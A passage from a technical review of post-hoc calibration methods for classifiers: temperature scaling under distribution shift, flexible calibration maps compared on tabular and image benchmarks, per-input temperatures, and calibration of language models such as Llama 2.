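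The method has the same drawback as adding outliers to the fitting data. In the logit-gap model, accuracy would fall from 90% to 50%, with an average of 70%, and the fitted temperature would be 4.72. The model would then be 20 points underconfident on undamaged images, compared with 8 points overconfident without scaling. Real networks do less badly, because noise lowers their confidence as well as their accuracy. Even so, Tomani and colleagues found that fitting on noisy images left ECE on undamaged ImageNet images about as high as without scaling. They attribute this to the single parameter. Isotonic regression fitted on the same noisy images remained calibrated on undamaged ones, because it can correct low and high confidences by different amounts.

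Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, use unlabelled test images to choose among several fitted temperatures. They pixelate the validation images at five strengths and fit a temperature to each of these five sets and to the original. At test time they compute the network's average confidence on the new images and use the temperature from the set with the closest average. A hundred unlabelled images are enough to make this choice. They also tried a simpler version that fits one temperature to all six sets pooled together.

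The choice is right only if equal average confidence implies roughly equal accuracy. Suppose pixelation reduces the logit gap from 4 to 3 and accuracy from 90% to 80%, which makes the correct temperature for the pixelated set 2.16. If photographs from a new camera also produce a gap of 3 but the model is right on only 60% of them, the correct temperature is 7.40. The method would still give 2.16 and leave the model 20 points overconfident.

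Salvador and colleagues also ran CPCS and TransCal on the same data, providing an independent test of both. The figures are ECE in per cent. SAFN is another domain adaptation method.

| Test data | Unscaled | Plain temperature scaling | CPCS | TransCal | Closest pixelated set | All sets pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet sketches | 22.3 | 16.1 | 38.8 | 52.2 | 10.7 | 15.9 |
| Office-Home, average | 14.0 | 13.9 | 13.9 | 11.3 | 14.3 | 12.5 |
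| VisDA, SAFN | 22.9 | 19.6 | 25.8 | 29.7 | 7.1 | 9.5 |
| VisDA, MDD | 23.3 | 24.6 | 24.2 | 25.9 | 22.7 | 18.1 |

On the sketches, both weighting methods did far worse than no scaling. The network had been trained only on ImageNet photographs, without adaptation, and Salvador and colleagues attribute the poor weights to the large difference between photographs and altered images. That difference can't fully explain TransCal's failures, since it also did worse than plain scaling for all six adapted networks they trained on VisDA. Wang and colleagues, however, had reported that TransCal cut the error on VisDA from 29.1% to 16.1% with MDD. Salvador and colleagues tested only on images that the adapted networks had not seen in training, which may account for part of the disagreement. TransCal's gains evidently depend a good deal on the set-up.

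Matching confidence worked well on the sketches but failed on Office-Home. In four of the twelve tasks there, it had the same ECE as plain scaling, which suggests that it had chosen the undamaged set. In one of the four, from artworks to clip art, the ECE was 28%. The adapted network was apparently about as confident on clip art as on artworks, so its confidence could not be used to detect that the temperature was wrong. Adaptation may make this more likely, because it trains the network to treat the two kinds of image alike.

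### Blending an easy and a hard temperature

Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift*, get a harder validation set without changing any images. They keep all the examples that the network got wrong and discard most of those it got right, until there are ten wrong answers for every right one. They fit one value of β = 1/T on the original set and another on the hard one, and blend the two:

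β = α × β_easy + (1 − α) × β_hard

The weight α is the average confidence on the unlabelled test data divided by the average confidence on the original validation set. With β_easy = 0.8, β_hard = 0.3 and α = 0.7, the blend is 0.65, so the temperature rises from 1/0.8 = 1.25 to 1/0.65 = 1.54. If the data haven't shifted, α is close to 1 and the temperature barely changes, which avoids the worse calibration on undamaged images that results from fitting the temperature on a noisy validation set.

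Zou and colleagues tested the method, ACE, on a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet. The table gives ECE in per cent. The first two rows are versions of ImageNet-V2, and the second version contains the easiest images.

| Test images | Unscaled | Plain temperature scaling | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2, matched | 9.5 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| ImageNet-V2, easiest | 4.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Sketches | 24.6 | 15.8 | 10.4 |
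| Paintings and other renditions | 17.9 | 10.5 | 6.7 |
| Photographs chosen to fool an older network | 50.9 | 42.6 | 38.1 |

The improvement on the sketches is almost the same as the one from matching pixelated sets, though the two results come from different networks. Both methods estimate the shift from average confidence, so both should work poorly when a network is confidently wrong. ACE barely reduced the error on the photographs in the last row.

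The formula for α makes this worse, because α falls only in proportion to the network's average confidence. If that confidence is 80% on validation images and 60% on much harder ones, α is 0.75 and three quarters of the weight stays on the easy fit. When Zou and colleagues tried many values of α on labelled test data, the formula's value was close to the best one for the matched ImageNet-V2 images but not for the sketches or the photographs in the last row.

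They also compared ACE with noisy validation images, using splines instead of temperatures. On the sketches, ACE lowered ECE from 19.6% to 6.9%, and the noisy images lowered it to 8.0%. On the easiest ImageNet-V2 images, ACE lowered it from 1.3% to 1.1%, but the noisy images raised it to 9.3%. Someone who doesn't know how large the shift will be has good reason to prefer a method that uses the test data.

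### Learning from several labelled sources

An organisation that has used a model in many places may have labelled data from each of them. Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, use such data to predict temperatures for a place that has no labels. They first fit a separate temperature for each place with labels. They then fit a linear regression that takes the network's internal features for each validation example and predicts the temperature of the place it came from. The regression then predicts a temperature for each new input, so nobody has to know where the input came from.

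The table gives ResNet-50's average ECE, in per cent, on sources that Yu and colleagues held back from fitting. They fitted the single temperature in the comparison to pooled data from all the known sources, so its fitting data already included some variety.

| Test data | Unscaled | One temperature | Predicted temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged ImageNet images | 6.9 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| Microscope images of cells | 26.2 | 13.8 | 5.3 |
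| Photographs of landmarks | 11.4 | 10.8 | 9.8 |

The result on cells is the most impressive, because the regression learned from only four experimental batches and was tested on fourteen others. The result also held for two other networks. The test on damaged images was easier than it looks, because the regression only had to interpolate. It learned from undamaged images and images with the weakest and strongest damage, and was tested on the same kinds of damage at the three strengths in between.

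That matches the theory in the paper, which bounds the error on a new source by the error on the known ones plus a measure of how far the new source is from any mixture of them. A twenty-first hospital is a reasonable candidate for the method if it resembles some of the first twenty, but if its scanner produces images unlike any of theirs, the bound guarantees very little. More flexible regressions were not significantly better, so the linear model's simplicity does not seem to limit the method.

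### Driving at night

Segmentation networks, which assign a class such as road or pedestrian to every pixel, are a hard test for adjusting temperatures without data from the new setting. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues, 2023) took networks trained on European street scenes, photographed by day and mostly in good weather, and tested them on Indian streets and on scenes with fog, rain, snow or darkness. Newer networks segmented the difficult scenes much better than older ones, but their calibration was no better. For every network, ECE was about forty times as high on the bad-weather scenes as on the original test images. A temperature fitted on the good-weather images brought only a small relative improvement on the difficult ones.

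They then tried a method that sorts the validation images into clusters and fits a temperature for each. A new image gets the temperature of the nearest cluster. This helped little when the validation images came only from the European cities, even after they altered those images to add variety. It did help when the validation set included labelled images from all three collections. If the validation images were all taken by day, there is no cluster of night scenes to match a new night scene. Importance weighting has the same problem with blurred photographs when the validation set contains none.

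A different method worked better under strong shifts, even though it used no images from the new settings. It trains a small network to predict a temperature for every pixel from the image and its logits. de Jorge and colleagues found that it improved calibration most where the original networks were worst calibrated. One possible reason is that even sunny street scenes contain shadows, distant objects and blurred edges, from which the small network can learn to recognise hard regions without training on hard scenes. *DA-Cal* (2026) also varies the temperature and learns it without labels from the new setting, on the grounds that one temperature for all images is unrealistic when the two settings differ greatly.

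## How much more flexible calibration maps gain

When the validation and test data come from the same source and the validation set is reasonably large, the fitted temperature is close to the best one. Most of the remaining calibration error then comes from using a single number, and researchers have proposed dozens of more flexible maps that could remove it. On deep image networks, the best of these maps lower log loss only slightly more than temperature scaling does. They gain relatively more on small, older networks and on tabular data, although tabular models usually have little calibration error to correct.

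### The alternatives

For two classes, let p be the model's probability for the positive class and x its log-odds. The common maps replace x with one of these expressions:

| Map | New log-odds | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | x/T | 1 |
| Platt (affine) scaling | bx + c | 2 |
| Quadratic scaling | ax² + bx + c | 3 |
| Beta calibration | u ln p − v ln(1 − p) + w | 3 |

Quadratic scaling is exact when the logits are Gaussian with a different variance in each class, as derived earlier. One version of Platt scaling applies the slope and offset to p instead of x, and Silva Filho and colleagues warn that it miscalibrates a model that was already calibrated. For this version to leave 10%, 50% and 90% unchanged, the slope must be 5.49 and the offset −2.75, but these values turn a correct 99% into 94% and a correct 30% into 25%. Applying the slope and offset to the log-odds avoids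 this problem, because a slope of 1 and an offset of 0 leave every probability unchanged.

With K classes, the number of parameters can grow quickly:

| Map | New logit of class k | Parameters | With 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | z_k / T | 1 | 1 |
| Vector scaling | a_k z_k + b_k | 2K | 200 |
| Matrix scaling | W_k1 z_1 + … + W_kK z_K + b_k | K² + K | 10,100 |

Dirichlet calibration is matrix scaling on log probabilities, with a penalty on the offsets and on the entries of W that link different classes.

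Ensemble temperature scaling takes a weighted average of the temperature-scaled prediction, the original prediction and a uniform prediction. Its three free parameters are the temperature and two of the weights, since the weights must sum to one. None of the three predictions changes the network's ranking of the classes, so the average preserves accuracy. The uniform prediction also keeps every probability above zero.

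Other maps have no fixed formula. Isotonic regression fits the rising step function with the lowest Brier score on the validation set. It sorts the examples by predicted probability and merges neighbouring groups wherever the frequency of positives would otherwise fall. If five examples in order have the labels 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, the second and third must merge, and the fitted values are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The steps at the ends are often exactly 0 or 1, so a single test example there with the opposite label makes the log loss infinite. Centred isotonic regression joins the middles of the steps with straight lines, so different predictions stay different after calibration. Spline calibration fits a smooth curve and penalises curvature.

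Venn–Abers prediction runs isotonic regression twice for each new input, once with the input added as a negative and once as a positive. Suppose nine validation examples have the same stated probability as the new input, six of them are positive, and no neighbouring steps merge. The two runs give p₀ = 6/10 and p₁ = 7/10. The usual way to combine them is

p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁)

which is 63.6% here, compared with 66.7% from ordinary isotonic regression. In general, k positives among n such examples give (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. Nine positives out of nine give 90.9% instead of 100%, so Venn–Abers avoids infinite log loss.

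These step functions and curves handle two classes. With more classes, engineers usually fit one map per class, treating all other classes as negatives, and then rescale the results to sum to one. *Invertible Logits Transformation for Accuracy-Preserving Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration* (2026) points out that rescaling can shift probabilities that the separate maps had already calibrated. For example, with ten classes, each class's Venn–Abers map might rely on 48 similar validation examples. If the leading class was correct in all 48 cases and the other nine never were, the maps give 98% to the leading class and 2% to each of the others. These sum to 116%, so rescaling cuts the leading class to 84%.

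### A large map that starts from a temperature

Matrix scaling failed in 2017 because it had too many parameters for the available data. Berta and colleagues keep all those parameters in structured matrix scaling but make the map pay for using them. They first fit a temperature T and then compute

new logits = (I + D + M) z/T + b

where I is the identity matrix, D is a diagonal matrix that adjusts the slope of each class, M holds the cross-class terms, and b holds the offsets. With D, M and b all zero, this is temperature scaling. The second fit minimises

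average log loss + (K/n)(Σ b_k² + Σ D_kk²) + (K(K − 1)/n) Σ M_jk²

where n is the number of validation examples. A simpler version, structured vector scaling, leaves out M.

The penalties shrink as n grows, so the map can move further from a plain temperature when there is more data. They also depend on the number of classes. With 10 classes and 5,000 examples, a cross-class term of 0.1 adds 0.00018 to the objective, so even a tiny improvement in fit outweighs it. With 100 classes and as many examples, it adds 0.02, so the fitted map will have few such terms. Fitting the temperature first also helps, because it brings confident and less confident networks to a similar scale, so the same penalties suit both.

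Dirichlet calibration follows the opposite rule, with a lighter penalty on each cross-class term when there are more such terms. Berta and colleagues tried both directions on 33 tabular datasets and found that heavier penalties for larger groups of parameters generally did better. On 32 other datasets, the best settings from this search did no better than setting every constant to 1, so they used 1 throughout, as in the formula above. Fine-tuning to the test collection therefore does not explain the results.

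### Results on tables and images

Berta and colleagues tested the maps on the 1,365 tabular tasks described earlier, which cover 65 datasets. The table gives the average change in test loss, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Map | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | −0.0148 | −0.0024 |
| Vector scaling | −0.0053 | −0.0032 |
| Structured vector scaling | −0.0174 | −0.0034 |
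| Matrix scaling | +0.0642 | +0.0018 |
| Dirichlet calibration | −0.0089 | −0.0023 |
| Structured matrix scaling | −0.0210 | −0.0046 |
| Isotonic regression, one per class | +0.1893 | −0.0026 |

Temperature scaling achieved 70% of the best map's reduction in log loss but only about half of its reduction in Brier score. It looked weaker in a statistical test on the log loss ranks, which found no significant difference between temperature scaling and no calibration. In the same test, structured matrix scaling was significantly better than every other option.

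This doesn't mean that a temperature did nothing. The test ranks the maps within each dataset and ignores how far apart they are, so large gains on a few datasets count for no more than small ones. Matrix scaling shows the opposite effect: it had by far the worst average log loss of the logit-based maps in the table, yet its ranks were statistically tied with those of structured vector scaling. It improved somewhat more than half the datasets and did severe damage on some of the others. What the test does suggest is that on a typical tabular dataset, someone who fits a temperature shouldn't expect a dependable improvement in log loss. (The validation data had also served to choose the models' settings and, for most models, when to stop training. That could make the models look slightly too good on them and weaken every map.)

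The image results depend strongly on the network. LeNet-5 is a small design from the 1990s, and the others are deep networks. The table gives the change in log loss.

| Data and network | Temperature | Structured vector | Structured matrix | Matrix, no penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LeNet-5 | −0.023 | −0.073 | −0.080 | −0.077 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | −0.149 | −0.151 | −0.155 | −0.146 |
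| CIFAR-100, LeNet-5 | −0.134 | −0.219 | −0.273 | +8.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | −0.602 | −0.608 | −0.608 | +35.4 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | −0.047 | −0.049 | too large to fit | too large to fit |

For LeNet-5 on CIFAR-10, a temperature removed less than a third as much error as the structured matrix did. For the four deep networks, it removed 94% to 99% as much on both CIFAR datasets. This fits the 2017 suggestion that long training of a large network inflates all its logits together. LeNet-5 had much less of this general overconfidence. Most of its error lay in the slopes and offsets of particular classes, since the structured vector map reduced the error on CIFAR-10 by 0.073, compared with 0.080 for the structured matrix.

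Without penalties, matrix scaling raised log loss on CIFAR-100 by between 8 and 38. Uniform guessing among 100 classes has a log loss of only 4.6, so these maps must have been almost certain of many wrong answers. In 2017, matrix scaling raised the log loss of a ResNet-110 by only about 1. The later increases may be larger because the search for the parameters was better. A map with more parameters than examples can often fit the validation labels perfectly, and the validation log loss then keeps falling as the weights grow. A search that stops early leaves the weights smaller, which happens to limit the increase in log loss on new data.

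With two classes, overfitting is a much smaller risk because no map has more than three parameters. On 104 binary datasets, log loss fell by 0.0142 with temperature scaling, 0.0154 with Platt scaling on the log-odds and 0.0181 with quadratic scaling. The first two were statistically tied, although Berta and colleagues had expected a large gap. The squared term in quadratic scaling made a larger and statistically significant difference, but its advantage appeared only with larger validation sets, and the three maps performed about equally well when examples were few.

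### Nearly 2,000 experiments

*CalArena* later reported a larger comparison, with nearly 2,000 experiments in seven parts. Each experiment pairs a trained model with a dataset, fits every map on the validation predictions and scores it on the test predictions. Two parts use older tabular models from a collection called TabRepo, and two use newer ones from TabArena. The other three use image networks.

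Berta and colleagues use win rates to combine Brier score reductions from experiments of very different difficulty. A map's win rate is the share of competing maps it beats on an experiment, averaged over all the experiments in a part. A map that beats 15 of 19 competitors scores 0.79. The uncorrected model is included as one of the competitors.

Quadratic scaling, Platt scaling on the log-odds and beta calibration had the best average win rates for two classes. Structured matrix scaling, structured vector scaling and ordinary vector scaling had the best for more classes. Splines came fourth in both cases. The top three maps in each case are all simple formulas in the log probabilities, which suggests that this form suits real miscalibration well, even though one slope is not enough.

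Since win rates do not measure the size of the gains, the next table gives the average reduction in Brier score, multiplied by 100. It also gives temperature scaling's rank by that reduction, with the uncorrected model included in the ranking.

| Part | Experiments | Temperature | Best map | Rank of temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabRepo, two classes | 832 | 0.24 | 0.36 (quadratic) | 11 of 20 |
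| TabArena, two classes | 314 | 0.14 | 0.25 (quadratic) | 11 of 20 |
| Images, two classes | 13 | 2.81 | 3.48 (Venn–Abers) | 12 of 20 |
| TabRepo, more classes | 520 | 0.41 | 0.65 (CatBoost) | 11 of 20 |
| TabArena, more classes | 84 | −0.02 | 0.03 (spline) | 10 of 20 |
| Images, more classes | 20 | 4.09 | 5.17 (structured matrix) | 8 of 20 |
| ImageNet | 8 | 0.32 | 0.42 (ensemble temperature) | 3 of 10 |

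Temperature scaling is in the middle of the field, but the field is close together. On the three image parts, it achieved between 76% and 81% of the best map's gain. On the tabular parts the share was mostly smaller, but the whole gain at stake was well under 0.01 in Brier score. For the newer tabular models with more than two classes, no map achieved anything worth having. (CatBoost is a general-purpose learning method that builds many decision trees. It had the best average on one part, but generic methods of this kind usually lost to maps designed for calibration.)

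A flexible map can also improve accuracy. On the image networks with several classes, structured matrix scaling raised accuracy by 0.8 percentage points on average and vector scaling by 0.6. An offset can move a class that the network usually scores too low into first place. Temperature scaling cannot improve accuracy because it never changes the predicted class, so it prevents some useful changes as well as harmful ones.

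Matrix scaling and Dirichlet calibration barely beat temperature scaling on win rates, although they have thousands more parameters on some datasets. Their average gains are worse. For image networks with several classes, Dirichlet calibration hardly reduced the Brier score, and matrix scaling raised it by 0.10 and cut accuracy by 4.4 points. The structured version has the same number of parameters and ranked first, so the damage comes from overfitting, not the form of the map. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) likewise argues that such maps can lose accuracy because they are expressive and are fitted on a small held-out set.

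The results change again with 1,000 classes. On ImageNet, ordinary vector scaling left the average Brier score unchanged, and structured vector scaling was only 0.0001 better than a single temperature. Fitting a separate map for each class made the results worse with every method except Platt scaling, which still did worse than a single temperature. Ensemble temperature scaling had the best Brier score in nearly every comparison, but it lowered log loss by only 0.026, compared with 0.040 for plain temperature scaling. Plain temperature scaling is a special case of the ensemble, which adds only two parameters. By the earlier approximation for estimation error, overfitting could explain that gap only if the validation set held about 70 images. More likely, the search for the ensemble's parameters did not reach the lowest log loss.

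When Berta and colleagues fitted vector scaling to raw logits instead of log probabilities on ImageNet, it never improved on the uncorrected model. Raw logits can include an offset that is the same for every class but varies from image to image. This offset doesn't affect the original probabilities, but vector scaling multiplies it by a different slope for each class, which turns it into noise. With temperature scaling, both inputs gave the same Brier score to five decimal places.

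These rankings measure full calibration, and temperature scaling does better when only the top class is measured. *Improving Multi-Class Calibration through Normalization-Aware Isotonic Techniques* (2025) reports that it has consistently strong results on top-class ECE. Similarly, in *CalArena*, temperature scaling lowered ECE by 8.6 points for image networks with several classes, and the best map lowered it by 8.9. A more flexible map therefore gains very little for someone who uses only the confidence of the predicted class, but more for someone who needs every class probability.

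The benchmark contains no language models, and its validation and test data come from the same datasets, so it doesn't test how the maps perform on shifted data. Each map ran with fixed settings, which may disadvantage those that need tuning, and several recent maps were left out because they were too slow or lacked usable code. The researchers who ran the benchmark also designed the structured maps and quadratic scaling, though they have published their code and data for others to check.

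### Why binning looks better than it is

The choice of score matters most for binned maps, as the 2017 results for histogram binning suggested. On TabRepo's two-class tasks, a histogram with equal numbers of examples per bin lowered ECE by 2.4 points, more than any other map. But it raised the Brier score by 0.0044, the worst result of any map.

A small example shows how both can happen. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 72% to half of its positive predictions and is right on 70% of them, and assigns 92% to the other half and is right on 90%. ECE is 0.02 and the Brier score is 0.3008. A bin that covers both groups replaces every probability with 80%. ECE drops to zero, but the Brier score rises to 0.32. Removing the calibration error lowers the Brier score by 0.0008, while erasing the real difference between the groups raises it by 0.02.

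On ImageNet, an extreme case, the same histogram reduced top-class ECE by 2.8 points, nearly as much as temperature scaling, but accuracy fell by 74 percentage points. About one ImageNet photograph in 1,000 shows any given class, while the highest of ten equal bins holds a tenth of all photographs. Even if that bin contains every example of the class, only 1% of its photographs show that class, so the map cannot give any class a probability above about 1%. Accuracy falls because a typical photograph is in the highest bin for about 100 classes, which then have nearly equal probabilities. The resulting classifier has very low confidence and very low accuracy, so it is well calibrated by ECE.

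Isotonic regression has a milder form of the same problem, since its flat steps also merge different predictions. In *CalArena*, the centred version had better Brier scores on both tabular two-class parts. It did worse on the two-class image networks, though on only 13 experiments.

### Venn–Abers and the strength of the model

Venn–Abers did better in a separate test than in *CalArena*. Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, fitted five maps to 21 kinds of model on two-class tasks from TabArena. They did not include temperature scaling. Venn–Abers lowered log loss by 14.2% on average, beta calibration by 13.7% and Platt scaling by 9.8%. Beta calibration helped most often, in 67% of cases, compared with 63% for Venn–Abers and 50% for Platt scaling. However, Venn–Abers failed badly less often than beta calibration.

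On TabArena's two-class tasks in *CalArena*, by contrast, Venn–Abers ranked ninth, with about two thirds of quadratic scaling's reduction in Brier score. Berta and colleagues used only highly competitive models from TabArena, while Manokhin and Grønhaug included weak ones such as naive Bayes and nearest neighbours, whose log loss was often worse than that of a constant guess. Almost any sensible map improves such models by a large percentage, and these large percentages weigh heavily in an average.

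The strongest models, however, seldom improved in log loss after calibration and often did worse. These were CatBoost, explainable boosting machines and TabICL, a network pretrained on many tables. The maps may not account for all of the decline, because Manokhin and Grønhaug had to hold back some training data to fit them, so the calibrated models learned from fewer examples than the uncalibrated ones. An engineer with a small dataset faces the same trade-off whether fitting a temperature or using Venn–Abers.

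Venn–Abers did poorly on tabular tasks with more than two classes. It increased top-class ECE on both parts of *CalArena* with such tasks, and on the newer models it also worsened the Brier score. Rescaling may be responsible, because Venn–Abers pulls probabilities away from 0% and 100%, which is harmless for one class but adds up over many, as in the ten-class example. Computing time can also matter, since Venn–Abers more than doubled the average prediction time in Manokhin and Grønhaug's tests.

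### A temperature for each input

All the maps so far apply one fixed formula or curve to every prediction. Another family also divides the logits by T but lets T vary between predictions, which adds flexibility without changing the predicted class. In parameterised temperature scaling, for instance, a small neural network computes the temperature from the logits.

Joy and colleagues' method instead uses the classifier's internal features to set a temperature for each image. A variational autoencoder, a type of compression network, learns to place each class in its own cluster. It then computes how typical a new image is of each cluster, and a small second network turns those values into a temperature. Images between clusters tend to get higher temperatures. Compared with a single temperature, the method lowered a WideResNet's ECE from 0.93% to 0.76% on CIFAR-10 and from 3.76% to 2.95% on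 CIFAR-100.

These are small gains on a noisy measure, and Joy and colleagues give no log loss or Brier scores in their main results. They also tested whether the features help to separate right answers from wrong ones, and the features seem to add a little information. They let the classifier decline its least confident predictions and averaged its accuracy on the rest over all rates of refusal. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the average was 93.96% without scaling, 93.62% with one temperature and 94.03% with a temperature for each image. On Tiny-ImageNet, it rose from 79.8% without scaling to 81.3% with a temperature for each image, but the unscaled results varied by about two points between training runs.

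Simpler signals may do nearly as well. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* sets the temperature from the gap m between the two largest logits. With two classes, that gap and the desired confidence p determine the temperature exactly:

T = m / ln(p / (1 − p))

With more than two classes, the gap between the two largest logits and the desired confidence p limit the temperature T to a range only if p is above one half. For ten classes, a gap of 4 and a desired confidence of 80%, T lies between 1.12 and 2.89, depending on the other eight logits. The largest logit alone would not limit T.

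Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, need just two parameters. They rank each prediction's confidence among those in the validation set and compute

T = a(1 − q) + b

where q is the share of validation predictions with equal or lower confidence. The least confident predictions get a temperature near a + b and the most confident get b. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, ECE was 8.6% without correction, 5.3% with one temperature, 3.1% with isotonic regression and 2.6% with this method. On ImageNet, the same design went from 3.7% to 2.3% with one temperature and 1.6% with two parameters.

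Some of Chakraborty and colleagues' other figures cast doubt on the size of the advantage. For a ResNet-50 on a version of CIFAR-100 with very unequal class sizes, a single temperature lowered ECE only from 48.6% to 44.3%, while their two-parameter method reached 5.1%. One extra parameter is unlikely to explain that difference. A single temperature can bring average confidence down to almost any accuracy, and they fitted their own method by log loss on a validation set too. If that set was enough for their method to correct the network's overconfidence, it should have been enough for a properly fitted temperature. The search for the single temperature may well have stopped early, as seems to have happened in other studies.

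Their comparison of simple and complex versions of their own method does not depend on that search. They replaced the straight line in q with a line of up to ten segments. With ten segments, ECE for a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-100 fell from 2.26% to 2.25%, but on heavily damaged versions of the same images it rose from 9.9% to 10.6%.

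## Whether the limits bind in language models

A language model is also a classifier whose classes are the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its vocabulary. At each step it predicts which token comes next. Giovannotti and Gammerman, who stated both limits of temperature scaling in 2024, tested the method on Llama 2 7B, a small model Meta released in 2023. Studies from 2026 add evidence from other open models with at most 27 billion parameters, so none of this work covers the strongest current models.

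### Yes and no in Llama 2

The questions came from BoolQ, which pairs Wikipedia passages with yes/no questions. Giovannotti and Gammerman shuffled the 12,697 questions, set aside a fifth for fitting their own method, Venn–Abers prediction, and tested on the other 10,156. They read the logits of a "yes" token and a "no" token at the first step of the model's answer.

Llama 2 has one token for "Yes" at the start of a word and another for the same letters anywhere in a word, so the researchers tried both pairs of answer tokens. They computed the softmax both over the whole vocabulary and over only the two tokens in each pair. For each combination, they measured the ECE of the "yes" probability at many temperatures.

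| Answer tokens | Softmax over the whole vocabulary | Softmax over the two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a word | Lowest ECE near T = 1.8, rising fast on either side | Several dips, lowest ECE near T = 33 |
| Anywhere in a word | High ECE at every T | Lowest ECE at a fairly low T |

Giovannotti and Gammerman measured ECE on the test questions at each temperature, so the lowest point of each curve is the best that any single temperature could do by that measure. That minimum doesn't depend on validation data, search or shift, so the remaining error comes from using a single scalar. The rest of the curve shows how much a badly chosen temperature would raise ECE, but not how far off a fitted temperature would be, because they didn't fit one. If they had fitted one on the 2,541 matching questions they had set aside, sampling error would have been small.

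They conclude that temperature scaling is highly sensitive to the choice of temperature, whereas Venn–Abers had a low ECE at every temperature above 1. But they refitted Venn–Abers at each temperature, and temperature scaling would be just as stable if it were refitted too. For example, dividing all the logits by 10 before fitting gives a temperature one tenth as large and the same final probabilities. Shuffling the questions also made the calibration and test data match, as the Venn–Abers guarantee requires.

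### Probability that leaks into the vocabulary

The vocabulary of Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens, and a higher temperature spreads probability more evenly across all of them. Suppose that "yes" has a logit of 20, "no" has 18 and each of the other 31,998 tokens has 5.

| Temperature | Yes, whole vocabulary | No, whole vocabulary | Yes, two answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.3% | 11.8% | 88.1% |
| 1.5 | 36.8% | 9.7% | 79.1% |
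| 2 | 5.2% | 1.9% | 73.1% |
| 33 | 0.005% | 0.005% | 51.5% |

With the whole vocabulary, the probabilities of both answers approach 1/32,000 as T grows. If 60% of the correct answers are "yes", ECE then approaches 60 percentage points, because the model gives "yes" almost no probability on any question. With only two tokens, both probabilities approach 50% and ECE approaches 10 points. This explains why the full-vocabulary curve rises so fast above its minimum.

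The combination that failed at every temperature probably did so for a related reason. A new word normally follows "Answer:", so the start-of-word "Yes" should have a higher logit than the other "Yes". A token with a lower logit than another can't have a probability above 50% at any temperature. This is a real limit of the single scalar, but an engineer can avoid it by applying the softmax to the two answers alone.

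The minimum near T = 33 may not indicate good calibration. At that temperature, even a logit gap of 13 gives a probability just under 60%, so many predictions may share one of the ten bins that Giovannotti and Gammerman used, where opposite errors cancel. For example, suppose half the questions have a gap of 6 in favour of "yes" and 45% of their answers are "yes", while the other half have a gap of 12 and 69% of their answers are "yes". At T = 33 the predicted probabilities are 54.5% and 59.0%, which fall in the same bin. Their average is 56.8% and the actual frequency is 57%, so the ECE is only 0.002, even though each half is about ten points off. A temperature of 6 followed by an offset of −1.2 would correct both halves.

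The curve's several dips fit this explanation, because ECE can jump when a group of predictions crosses from one bin into the next. Log loss has only one minimum, so an engineer who fitted the temperature by minimizing log loss, as is usual, would not have to choose among the dips.

### Matched and shifted questions

A more direct test of the fitted value compares a temperature fitted on the right data with one fitted on the wrong data. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, although their aim was to promote a training method called CALM. They used four models that developers had trained on human preferences, which tends to make language models overconfident. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions from four collections, mostly on science, medicine and general knowledge.

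In the matched condition, the researchers used questions from the same collections for fitting and set aside 1,000 for calibration. In the shifted condition, they trained on Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions and responses, and presumably fitted the temperature on it too. The table gives top-class ECE in per cent, and its unscaled figures come from the shifted test.

| Model | Unscaled | Temperature, shifted | Temperature, matched | CALM, shifted | CALM, matched |
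|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 17.8 | 25.1 | 2.2 | 10.5 | 17.5 |
| Vicuna-7B | 5.8 | 9.5 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11.2 | 6.1 | 5.9 | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 33.5 | 27.4 | 5.6 | 8.2 | 25.3 |

Using the shifted temperature instead of the matched one accounts for more than 20 points of ECE for Llama and Mistral and more than 6 for Vicuna. For OLMo, the two temperatures did almost equally well. The matched temperatures left between 2 and 6 points, which is roughly the most that could be due to the single scalar by this measure. On two of the four models, the shifted temperature was worse than no scaling.

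Jin and colleagues suggest that temperatures transfer badly partly because one number is too restrictive. When the temperature is fitted and tested on the same dataset, the results count against this explanation. The problem is that different datasets need different temperatures, and a vector of multipliers and offsets fitted on Alpaca could be just as wrong for exam questions.

CALM changes the model's weights. It gives every token in the vocabulary its own multiplier and offset within the training loss, and trains the model to predict its training data with these applied. At the same time, it adjusts the multipliers and offsets to make predictions on held-out inputs as uncertain as possible. This adjustment needs no labels, but it assumes that the model is overconfident.

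When trained on Alpaca, CALM had a lower ECE than the shifted temperature on three of the four models. But it reduced Mistral's accuracy from 59.8% to 51.6%, and its results for Llama and Mistral varied considerably between training runs. The matched temperature had a lower ECE than CALM for every model in both conditions, and it left accuracy unchanged. For someone with 1,000 labelled questions like those users will ask, fitting a temperature is the better first step. CALM is more attractive for a developer who doesn't know what users will ask.

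Jin and colleagues also tested free-form answers, training on one collection of factual questions and testing on another. CALM lowered the average calibration error from 8.5% to 6.7%, but the comparison did not include temperature scaling.

### Agreement in place of labels

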